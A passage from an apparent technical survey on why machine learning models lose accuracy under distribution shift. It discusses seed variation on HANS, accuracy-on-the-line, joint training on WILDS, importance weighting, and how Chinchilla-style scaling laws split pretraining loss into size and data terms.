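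McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It fails when subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the accuracy of the 100 runs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Over all the pairs where word overlap is misleading, it ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%, compared with 50% for guessing.

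Chance cannot explain this variation between runs. Even with only 1,000 test examples, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, but the standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17 points. Every run also scored at least 93% on the pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer, so the better runs were not simply answering "does not follow" more often.

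The runs also differ in where their weights lie. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who grouped the same 100 models by whether one can move between their weights without crossing a region of high loss. The groups closely matched the division between models that used sentence structure and those that relied on the words alone. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that the training loss has many minima that the optimizer is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences decide where a run ends up.

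The runs were fairly consistent on the other kinds of HANS example. They also varied little on passive sentences, one of the five types of pair where word overlap is misleading. For instance, "the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "the senators helped the managers". No run scored above 4% on these pairs, so the standard deviation was only one point.

McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation from repeating BERT's pretraining as well. D'Amour and colleagues did this with their five pretrained copies and found that performance on this kind of test also depends on the pretraining seed.

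### Accuracy on the line

Among models of very different quality, accuracy under shift often follows ordinary accuracy closely. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. Both axes use the *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution's cumulative probability equals that accuracy.

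For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.2, a recreation of the original test set. It explained 99.6% for 219 models on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% for 162 models on satellite images taken in later years than the training data. Changing the model size, optimizer, training time or number of training examples moved models along the line, not away from it.

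The line usually runs below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy, but the loss is predictable. If every model lay exactly on the line, any two that were equally accurate under P would also be equally accurate under Q, so it would not matter which one training produced.

This finding is compatible with the differences between seeds on ImageNet-Sketch. If the accuracies in a plot have a standard deviation of 15 points, a line that explains 99% of the variance still leaves a standard deviation of about 1.5 points around it, several times the 0.257 that Jordan measured. But differences as large as those on HANS would be easy to see in such a plot, so the shifts with tight lines must be of a different kind.

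Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which classifiers' accuracies before and after a shift fall close to a line on the probit scale. The inputs in each of two classes are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction. The shift multiplies the class means by α, moves them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. In high dimensions, Δ is nearly at right angles to the weights of any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of it, so the movement along Δ hardly affects the classifier's accuracy. On the probit scale, accuracy under Q is therefore about α/γ times accuracy under P. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, every such classifier with 95% accuracy before the shift scores about 87.5% after it.

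The theorem applies to classifiers chosen independently of the shift, but the near-optimal set contains others. Suppose β is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the best possible ordinary accuracy is 95%. Tilting the best classifier's weights by 0.2 radians in any direction lowers its ordinary accuracy to 94.7%. After the shift, the tilted classifier scores 87.0% if the direction is unrelated to Δ, but 89.0% if the tilt is towards Δ. A pipeline that returned the 87.0% classifier would have a selection term of about two points, even though all models trained only on data from P would lie almost exactly on the line.

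D'Amour and colleagues analyzed networks with random first layers and found that a small shift chosen to harm one network roughly tripled its risk. The same shift hardly affected networks that had the same risk before the shift but independently drawn first layers. How far equally accurate models diverge therefore depends on whether the shift lies in a direction where their predictions differ.

### Exceptions to the line

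Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on a new hospital's images in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on the new hospital's images. The variation remained large when they averaged each model type's accuracy over ten training runs, so much of it must come from systematic differences between model types, which a study of seeds within one pipeline would miss. Strong data augmentation, in which models train on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

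Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also weakens the trend. The line explained only 44% of the variance when the noise was equally strong in every direction, compared with 93% when the noise varied in the same directions as the images. Noise that is equally strong in every direction adds variation where ordinary images hardly vary, so the training data provide little information about how a model should respond to it. The exact fits that absorbed label noise in such directions had the same weakness.

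Pretraining can change the line too. On wildlife camera photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2, networks trained only on ImageNet, not CIFAR-10, lost less accuracy than the usual line predicts.

The shifts a benchmark includes also affect whether a line appears and which way it slopes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests standard methods on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which colour is correlated with the label. These methods stay accurate when the correlation weakens slightly but do badly when it reverses.

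Suppose each model uses colour on some fraction of the images and shape on the rest, and that shape gives the right label 75% of the time. If colour is right 90% of the time under P, relying more on colour raises ordinary accuracy from 75% towards 90%. On a test set where colour is right 80% of the time, it also raises accuracy, from 75% towards 80%, so a plot of test-set accuracy against ordinary accuracy slopes upwards. On a test set where colour is right only 10% of the time, it lowers accuracy from 75% towards 10%, and the plot slopes downwards. Someone who saw only the first test set might conclude that improving ordinary accuracy is enough. The failure on the second comes from a conflict between P and Q rather than from selection, because the most accurate model under P has to use colour.

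### Language models pretrained from different seeds

Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use models that are now old. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained nine new copies of each of five more modern text-generating models, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, they studied 50 runs.

Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was largely stable across seeds, except in two of the ten runs of the largest model. Training loss spiked in both runs, so they are better examples of failed optimization than of different but equally good solutions.

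The individual answers were less stable. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between seeds, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If answers are spread evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option about 62% of the time. As with the image classifiers on ObjectNet, models with similar accuracy gave many different answers. But the study used ordinary tests rather than designed shifts, and even its largest model is tiny by current standards, so it does not measure the selection term for the language models now in use.

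Larger experiments are rare because each extra seed requires another full pretraining run. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one by Madaan and colleagues (2024), who pretrained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture but did not release the intermediate checkpoints.

### Seed spread as a lower bound

As in the previous section, if a retrained model is as accurate under P but has lower risk under Q, the original model's selection term is at least the difference between their risks under Q. For several runs that are equally accurate under P within some tolerance, the average selection term is at least their average risk under Q minus the lowest risk under Q among them.

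The table applies this to four of the tests, with accuracies in percent. The ResNet-50 gaps are estimated from a normal distribution, where the best of 50 draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The BERT gaps come directly from the 100 runs. The tolerance needed to include every run is about half a point for ResNet-50 and 1.2 points for BERT.

| Model and shifted test | Ordinary accuracy | Average under shift | Best run minus average |
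|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pixelated images | 75.9 | 19.7 | about 5.4 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 75.9 | 25.9 | about 0.5 |
| BERT, misleading word overlap | 84 | 28 | 27 |
| BERT, passive sentences | 84 | 1 | 3 |

On pixelated images, accuracy falls by 56 points, and choosing the best of 50 seeds would recover about a tenth of that drop. On ObjectNet, it would recover about a hundredth of the drop. On HANS, where word overlap is misleading, the best run recovers nearly half of a drop similar in size to the one on pixelated images, although the comparison is rough because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two.

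The bound depends on the number of runs. For a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best run and the average is 1.5 standard deviations with 10 runs and 3.2 with 1,000. This gap keeps growing with more seeds, but so slowly that extra seeds alone are unlikely to explain the rest of the drop on pixelated images.

More seriously, the bound leaves out any bias that all the runs share. The 100 BERT runs give nearly identical answers on the passive sentences, and those answers are nearly always wrong. Another predictor in the class might match them on MNLI and also handle passives. The selection term would then be close to 100 points, and the bound of 3 points would miss almost all of it. But if no predictor in the class does both, the error belongs to conflict or approximation. The same uncertainty applies to most of the 56 points that ResNet-50 loses on pixelated images, and some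 of those points may be unrecoverable because pixelation destroys information.

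## Is the accuracy that all models lose due to selection or to misspecification?

When every run of a training pipeline loses about the same accuracy on shifted data, comparing seeds cannot explain the loss. Either the hypothesis class contains a predictor that does well under both P and Q but training on P never returns it, or the class contains no such predictor. Researchers can investigate which is true by adding data from Q to the training set and checking whether the same kind of model then does well under both distributions.

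### The joint-training test

Let g be the predictor we get by training the same class on a mixture of examples from P and Q. If g does at least as well as f̂ under P, its improvement under Q, R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(g), is a lower bound on the selection term, just as it is for a model retrained from another seed. If g does slightly worse than f̂ under P, the bound still holds when the tolerance is wide enough to include g.

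In Example A, where the label is x_1 and the two features are equal under P but independent under Q, joint training returns the weights (1,0). These have zero risk under both distributions, so the lower bound is 1/2, the whole selection term. In Example B, where straight lines approximate a parabola, training on equal amounts of both distributions returns the line 2x − 2/3. Its risk under Q is 16/180, compared with 241/180 for the line trained on P alone. But its risk under P is also 16/180, sixteen times that of the best line for P, so it is not near-optimal under P. A developer who looked only at the improvement under Q would wrongly attribute the loss to selection instead of conflict.

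A joint model that does badly is weaker evidence than one that does well, because training may have missed a good predictor in the class. Training a model on Q alone helps explain the failure. If that model does well under Q and no joint model can match it without getting worse under P, the likely cause is a conflict between fitting P and fitting Q. If the model trained on Q alone also does badly, the class may be too limited for Q, or the labels may be too noisy for any predictor.

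### The joint error in domain adaptation theory

*Domain adaptation* is the study of learning from one distribution for use on another. In this field, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that contains a close relative of the joint-training test. For a classification problem, let h be the predictor in F with the lowest sum of error rates under P and Q, and let λ be that sum, called the *joint error*. Let D be the largest difference between P and Q in the probability that two members of F give different labels. Then

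R_Q(f̂) ≤ R_P(f̂) + D + λ

The proof has three steps. Under Q, f̂ can be wrong only where h is wrong or where f̂ and h disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most D higher under Q than under P. Under P, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which has probability at most R_P(f̂) + R_P(h). Adding these gives the bound, since λ is R_P(h) + R_Q(h).

The joint error λ is high when no predictor in F does well under both distributions, so it reflects misspecification and conflict. D is high when predictors that agree under P can disagree under Q, which is the condition for a large selection term. For example, if f̂ has an error rate of 5% under P and 40% under Q, and λ is 5%, D must be at least 30 percentage points.

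Like the earlier bound of τ + 2v, the bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) limits the sum of conflict and selection, but it has separate terms for changes in the inputs and in the labelling rule. With unlimited training data, the sum is at most 2(r + v), where r measures how much the labelling rules differ on inputs from P, and v is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of inputs. If r is 3% and v is 5%, the sum is at most 16 percentage points.

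### Satellite images, wheat and cells

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras or years. They argue that developers should measure the effect of a shift by comparing two models on the same shifted data. Comparing one model's accuracy under P and Q can mislead, because the task may be harder under Q. In images of wheat fields, for example, wheat heads are harder to tell apart where the plants grow more densely.

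Koh and colleagues therefore ran a joint-training comparison on several datasets. They replaced part of the original training set with examples from Q, so the joint model was not trained on more data. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over at least three runs. Koh and colleagues did not report the joint model's accuracy under P in the wheat and cell comparisons.

| Task and shift | P, ordinary | P, joint | Q, ordinary | Q, joint |
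|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite images, later years | 59.7 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 57.4 |
| The same, region with the lowest accuracy | 58.3 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| Wheat heads, new continents | 77.1 | – | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| Genetic treatments from cell images, new batches | 35.9 | – | 29.9 | 39.8 |

The satellite images are the clearest case. Ordinary training used images from 2002 to 2013, and the shifted test images date from 2016 onwards. The joint model was 0.7 points less accurate on the older images, so if we tolerate that loss, the selection term is at least 4.4 points. The rest of the 6.7-point drop may come from harder images, conflict, or a part of the selection term that the test missed.

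The loss in Africa was much larger than the average loss. The ordinary model was right on 69.1% of older African images but only 32.3% of later ones. The joint model was right on 48.6% of later images in its worst region, so it beat the ordinary model on later African images by at least 16.3 percentage points.

These gains are far larger than the differences between seeds. The standard deviation across runs of the ordinary model was 0.55 points on the later images and 1.25 points in the worst region. A developer who only retrained with new seeds would almost never have found a model as good as the joint one. Across WILDS, excluding two datasets scored on small subgroups, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary data. Koh and colleagues conclude that their results raise the question of when underspecification is a serious problem. But the standard deviation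 measures only the random part of selection, and the gains from joint training show that the systematic part can be large even when the random part is small.

The satellite results also show a weakness of the joint error. The joint model is wrong on 41.0% of older images and 42.6% of later ones, so λ is at most 83.6%. Adding the ordinary model's 40.3% error under P takes the theorem's bound above 100%, even though the joint model does almost as well as the ordinary model on older images and much better on later ones. The bound includes all errors, even those that no predictor could avoid, whereas the test above compares two models on the same task.

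In the wheat data, the gain from joint training varies by site. At one site in Arizona, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 48.9%, but at a Canadian site it rose only from 77.1% to 78.3%. Even the joint model did relatively badly at the Arizona site, where leaves hide some of the wheat heads and the photographs have strong contrast. Some of the remaining error there is probably unavoidable.

The wheat and cell comparisons are harder to interpret than the satellite one. For wheat, Koh and colleagues put half of the images from each photography session in the joint training set and tested on the other half. The cell dataset has photographs of two places in each small well of a laboratory plate, and one could be in the training set while the other was in the test set. The joint model may therefore have learned features of particular sessions or wells that would not help it elsewhere in Q.

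The joint cell model's 39.8% accuracy is not the highest achievable either, since the best entrants in a public competition reached nearly perfect accuracy on a fuller version of the same data. They had larger images with more colour channels, and they used labelled control samples from the new batches and the known arrangement of treatments on the plates.

### Noise that a network has not seen

The largest gap appears in an older experiment on distorted photographs, reported in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort images into 16 categories, such as dogs, cars and chairs. Some images had salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Others had uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount.

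Networks trained on one distortion outperformed human observers on that distortion but often failed on others. For two kinds of noise that look similar to people, a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained single networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Each network was highly accurate on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise it had not seen, where chance is 6.25%. A network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%. If one network can handle all nine conditions, the selection term on the left-out noise is at least 56 percentage points.

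No network in the experiment trained on all nine, so that condition is a plausible inference. The two networks trained on eight distortions each handled one of the two kinds of noise along with seven other conditions. Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion also did better on both distortions than networks trained on only one for half as long, though the extra training may explain much of that improvement.

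Human observers perform well across many distortions, which shows that this is possible in principle but not that a ResNet-50 can do it. The relevant evidence for a ResNet-50 is the result of joint training with the same architecture.

### When the labels follow a different rule

Joint training is much less promising when the same input should receive different labels under P and Q. Suppose that among people with identical census records, 70% earn more than $50,000 in California but only 20% do in Puerto Rico. The better guess is a high income in California, which is wrong for 30% of them, and a low income in Puerto Rico, which is wrong for 20%. No predictor that sees only these records can make the better guess in both places, however flexible it is.

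*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that changes in the labelling rule are common in tabular data, meaning data with a fixed set of named columns. The paper studied census and traffic records from different places and years, including 169 pairs of distributions on which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. It split each drop by comparing losses under both labelling rules on inputs that were common in both distributions. A change in the labelling rule was the main cause in at least 80% of the pairs. The paper also reports that this change caused over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs.

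This percentage measures conflict only indirectly, because a change in labels can make the task harder without creating a conflict. If the share of high earners among people with the same record falls from 90% to 60%, the best guess for each of them is still "high earner", but the error rate of that guess rises from 10% to 40%.

To exclude unavoidable error, Liu and colleagues also report the *relative regret*:

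[R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f_Q)] / R_Q(f_Q)

The numerator of the relative regret is the sum of conflict and selection. A high relative regret shows that the class contains a better predictor for Q, but not whether that predictor also does well under P. Both measurements are needed to identify conflict as the likely cause. The relative regret is high in several of their settings where the labelling rule changes, and low in five widely used comparisons between demographic groups.

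Their most detailed example is the move from California to Puerto Rico. The accuracy of XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, fell by 10.3 points, and the changed labelling rule accounted for 89% of the drop. Adding a column for English proficiency shrank the drop to 2.1 points. So the original inputs had omitted something relevant to income, and a more flexible function of those inputs could not have replaced it. The column did not noticeably help with the move from California to South Dakota.

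A changed labelling rule also weakens the linear relationship between accuracy under P and Q. For the move to Puerto Rico, a linear fit explained 19% of the variance in accuracy under Q. In a simulated shift from younger to older Californians, where the labelling rule changed little, it explained 84%. Accuracy still fell by 11.2 points in that simulation, which could be due to selection or to older people's incomes being harder to predict. A joint-training comparison would help distinguish these two causes.

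The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends this study and covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. Changes in the labelling rule were still the most common kind of shift. The revision is a larger version of the same project, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

WILDS includes similar evidence from outside its main collection. Koh and colleagues tried to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell. They could not train a single model that worked across all the cell types, even with training examples from each. They suggest that the model family or the available inputs may not be rich enough.

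Koh and colleagues' analysis of police stops in New York points to noise instead. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training a separate model for the worst-affected groups did not reduce the differences, so neither selection nor conflict explains them. They suggest that biased policing may have made the data noisier for some groups.

Liu and colleagues expect changed labelling rules to be rarer in vision and language, because an image or a sentence usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. That fits the contrast between satellite images and census records. But joint training can make a changed rule look like selection if the distribution can be identified from the input. Suppose y = x_1 under P and y = −x_1 under Q, where x_1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and x_3 is 0 under P and 1 under Q. Training on P alone can return x_1, which has a risk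 of 4 under Q. If F contains only linear functions, no near-optimal predictor does better under Q, so the conflict term is 4. If F also contains products of features, x_1(1 − 2x_3) predicts y exactly under both distributions, so the selection term is 4.

Joint training would find this second predictor, but nothing in the data from P favors it. A large network may likewise detect a new camera or kind of noise and learn a separate rule for it. Success in the joint test shows that one model can perform well on both distributions, but not that it has learned one general rule.

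### Reweighting the training data

If P and Q overlap and the labelling rule stays the same, developers can prepare a model for Q without collecting new labels. They multiply the loss on each training example by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its input's density under Q to that under P. The expected value of the weighted loss is then the risk under Q. Shimodaira (2000) studied this method, called *importance weighting*, for misspecified models.

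Under misspecification, the weights change which predictor is best. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 under P and have density 2x under Q, and let F again be all straight lines. Without weights, the best line for the parabola is x − 1/6. With weights of 2x, it is 1.2x − 0.3. The weights reduce the risk under Q from 0.0056 to 0.0033 but raise the risk under P from 0.0056 to 0.0100. No straight line can fit the whole curve, and the weighted line fits better near 1 but worse near 0.

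A model that can fit every training example exactly does not have to trade error on some examples for error on others. With positive weights, a weighted sum of non-negative losses is zero only if every loss is zero, so weighting does not change the set of exact fits. In linear regression, it also does not change which exact fit gradient descent reaches, because each step still adds only multiples of the training inputs to the parameters.

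With logistic loss and separable training data, weighting also has no lasting effect on the direction of a linear classifier. In the earlier maximum-margin example, the near training point had about three million times as much influence per unit of input as the far one when w = (5,0). If the far point counted 256 times as much, the near one would still have about 13,000 times its influence, and the ratio would keep growing.

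Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the same pattern in neural networks. Weighting had a substantial effect early on, but after enough training, the results for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

Penalizing the squared size of the network's weights restored some of the effect of the importance weights. With the penalty, training no longer minimizes the loss alone, so it has to trade some examples off against others. This is awkward because the influence of the importance weights then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect.

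Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, replied with a formal explanation of why the effect of weighting fades, based on the implicit bias of gradient descent and on margins. Weighting can still matter in practice, because training always stops after finitely many steps. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the benefit then depends on how the weights affect the margin and how well they balance the two distributions.

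Rebalancing clearly helped in a WILDS task to detect toxic comments. Ordinary training had an accuracy of 56.0% on the worst-performing demographic group. Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, raised it to 70.0%. Two other methods reached about 66%, and Koh and colleagues attribute their gains to also sampling the minority group more often. All of these runs were stopped early using a validation set, which may be why the effect had not faded.

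Reweighting is therefore a useful but limited test. If it changes the fully trained model and reduces risk under Q, the model was probably trading error on some examples for error on others, as a model from a misspecified class must. If reweighting has no effect, the network may fit every training example. That does not show that a better exact fit exists or measure the selection term. In Examples A and B, no suitable weights exist because almost all of Q lies outside the inputs seen under P.

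### Missing data or a poor algorithm?

The main objection to the joint-training test is that the joint model was trained on labelled examples from Q and f̂ was not. A large selection term may therefore mean that the algorithm made the best possible use of its training data but the data were insufficient.

In Example A, this objection is correct in a precise sense. Data from P, where x_1 and x_2 are always equal, cannot show whether the true rule is y = x_1 or y = x_2. Unlabelled inputs from Q do not help either, because they are the same in both cases. Any algorithm that returns a linear predictor must therefore return the same weights (w_1, w_2), or the same distribution over them, whichever rule is true. For fixed weights, the two possible risks under Q are

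(w_1 − 1)² + w_2² and w_1² + (w_2 − 1)²

The sum of the two risks is never below 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Choosing the weights at random does not improve this guarantee, because the expected sum is also at least 1. Gradient descent from zero returns (1/2, 1/2), which has a risk of exactly 1/2 in both cases, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower risk without further assumptions.

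Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved more general results of this kind for learners with labelled data from P and only unlabelled data from Q. They considered two conditions: the inputs have similar distributions under P and Q, and some classifier in F has low error under both. If either condition fails, learning can fail, even when the labelling rule is the same under P and Q. A successful joint-training test supports the second condition but does not establish the first.

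Even strong assumptions may not make the problem easy. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, showed that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when a small class contains a perfect predictor for Q. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, and the learner needs only an ordinary number of labelled examples from P. Unlabelled data from deployment can therefore reduce the selection term without new labels, but only under assumptions that connect the two distributions.

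These theorems concern the worst case, and real data may contain clues that the constructions leave out. Koh and colleagues tested three methods designed to find such clues by comparing groups within the training data. On later satellite images, the methods reached between 30.0% and 31.7% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 32.3% for ordinary training and 48.6% for joint training, so none of them recovered any of the 16.3-point gap between the two. Wang and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones on tabular data, where the choice of model class and training settings mattered more.

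In these cases, the methods tested mostly failed to reduce the selection term, but a better algorithm could still exist. The human observers in the distortion experiment coped with unfamiliar noise without practising on it, so the missing information could also come from sources other than labelled examples from Q. But people have a lifetime of visual experience, which a network trained from scratch on one set of photographs lacks.

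A small number of labels from Q can be valuable if developers choose them well. In the Puerto Rico example, Liu and colleagues first identified the kinds of people for whom the labelling rule seemed to have changed most, such as college graduates in business and education. They then added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data for five standard methods. Examples from the identified group improved accuracy more than examples drawn at random from the whole population.

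## Which errors matter most in large language models?

Large language models learn mostly through *pretraining*, in which they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Training goes through most of that text only about once, so the model does not come close to fitting every example exactly. This makes the classical error terms useful again, and researchers have estimated how they shrink as models and datasets grow. But these estimates describe average loss on ordinary text, and models with the same average loss can behave differently on unusual prompts.

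### One pass over the data

A network normally has to process the same examples many times to fit every one exactly. In a single pass, each update uses text that is new to the network, so the loss on that text just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the loss on other new text. For this reason, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the smoothed training loss in place of a test loss when they trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind.

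They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This was only roughly a single pass over the data, since training covered the books in the collection 0.75 times and the computer code 0.13 times, but one large set of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues started from a version of the classical decomposition. Let f_N be the best transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with N parameters, and let f̂ be the model that one pass over D tokens returns. Then

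R_P(f̂) = R_P(f_Bayes) + [R_P(f_N) − R_P(f_Bayes)] + [R_P(f̂) − R_P(f_N)]

The first bracket is the approximation error. The second combines estimation and optimization error, which are hard to separate in a single pass because every extra training step also uses extra data. They approximated the whole loss with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

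L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E stands for the loss of the best possible predictor, A/N^α for the approximation error and B/D^β for the second bracket. Leaving N out of the last term is an assumption based on convergence rates for stochastic gradient descent that do not depend on the number of parameters. The fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the loss falls more slowly than it would if both were about 1/2, as theory for simpler cases suggested they might be.

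### The two terms for Chinchilla

The formula gives loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A loss of L nats means that the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of e^(−L). With the published constants, the size term for Chinchilla is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083 nats. The data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163 nats, so limited data added about twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited size did.

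Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published plot. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The optimizer that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them. The original team confirmed this. The table shows what each set of constants implies for Chinchilla, in nats.

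| Fit | Constant E | Size term | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 |

In the corrected fit, the size and data terms are about equal and add up to 0.157 nats, so Chinchilla gives the actual next token about 15% less probability than a predictor with a loss of E would. Halving the size term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as many tokens.

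The correction also resolves a discrepancy over how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so raising N by 1% requires lowering D by about 1%. The loss is lowest when the effects of these two changes cancel, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, both products are 0.028 under the corrected constants, so its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best one. Under the original unrounded constants, they are 0.029 and 0.041, which favours more data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods in the original paper supported 20.

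DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had too little training data for its size, with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a size term of 0.050 nats and a data term of 0.132 nats. Its approximation error is lower than Chinchilla's, but its total loss is higher, and Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

### Can the terms be added?

More recent scaling laws question whether size and data contribute separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the additive formula makes its largest errors when a model is very large for its data or very small for its data. They propose

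L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which reduces to the Chinchilla law when k = 1. On their own training runs at Meta, the new formula cut the average prediction error for three held-out runs, larger than any used in the fit, from 5.17% to 0.70%. On seven such runs from another collection, called Farseer, the error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%, although the improvement was much clearer when only size or only data went beyond the fitted range.

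Their measurements show that increasing size and data together helps more than the additive law predicts, which corresponds to a k below 1. The error added by limited data then depends on model size. Suppose k is 1/2 and each of the two inner terms is 0.01. The approximation error is √0.01 = 0.1, and limited data add √0.02 − 0.1, or about 0.04. With an infinitely large model, the same amount of data would add 0.1. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports that when data are scarce, the loss gap between smaller and larger datasets widens as models grow. This agrees with the classical expectation that estimation error rises with the size of the class.

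If developers train on the same text repeatedly, estimation and optimization error also come apart, because extra steps no longer require extra data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that this is common in practice, whereas the Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, therefore count the distinct examples D separately from the total number processed, T. Their loss rises with the sum

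a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The formula's three terms, undercapacity, undertraining and overfitting, correspond closely to approximation, optimization and estimation error. The overfitting term grows with model size N, so a larger model needs more distinct data to keep it small. When data is plentiful and the model trains on it only once, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust these formulas. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the two-variable Chinchilla formula fits poorly compared with standard machine learning methods and has no theoretical basis. It recommends predicting the loss with a neural network instead. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) derives a law of the Chinchilla form, but for a simple quadratic model, which is very different from a transformer. The estimate that Chinchilla's limited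 size and limited data each add about 0.08 nats to its loss is therefore only as reliable as the additive formula.

### What the constant may hide

The constant E is by far the largest part of the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor because several next tokens are often possible. But E is a fitted number, the loss that the formula predicts as N and D go to infinity, so it also includes any error that transformers of every size share and that more data do not remove. The size term measures only the part of the approximation error that shrinks as models grow.

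Hoffmann and colleagues define even their ideal predictor on sequences up to a maximum length, so any loss caused by that limit counts as entropy. For example, if a novel introduces a character before the sequence starts, no model in the comparison can use that passage to predict the name. A weakness of the architecture or the training method would be just as hard to detect if all the models shared it.

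Such an error could be large enough to matter. In the corrected fit, E has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and the correction raised E by 0.12 nats, which is more than either the size term or the data term. From the fit alone, we could not distinguish a shared error of 0.05 nats from entropy. Scaling laws therefore show only that the size-dependent part of misspecification is small in language models, not that all of it is.

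### Prompts that never occur

Even a perfect average loss would leave some behaviour undetermined, as Reizinger and colleagues showed with an artificial language. Each sentence in the language consists of a's and b's and obeys two rules: the counts are equal, and no a comes after a b. They trained small transformers on sentences of up to 256 tokens, then tested the models on eight-token prompts that already break the second rule. No sentence in the language starts with such a prompt, so a model's response to it doesn't affect the test loss.

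The transformers nevertheless kept the counts equal when completing 43.7% of these prompts, while untrained networks never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more groups of transformers with additional examples of impossible prompts, using completions with unequal counts for one group and equal counts for the other.

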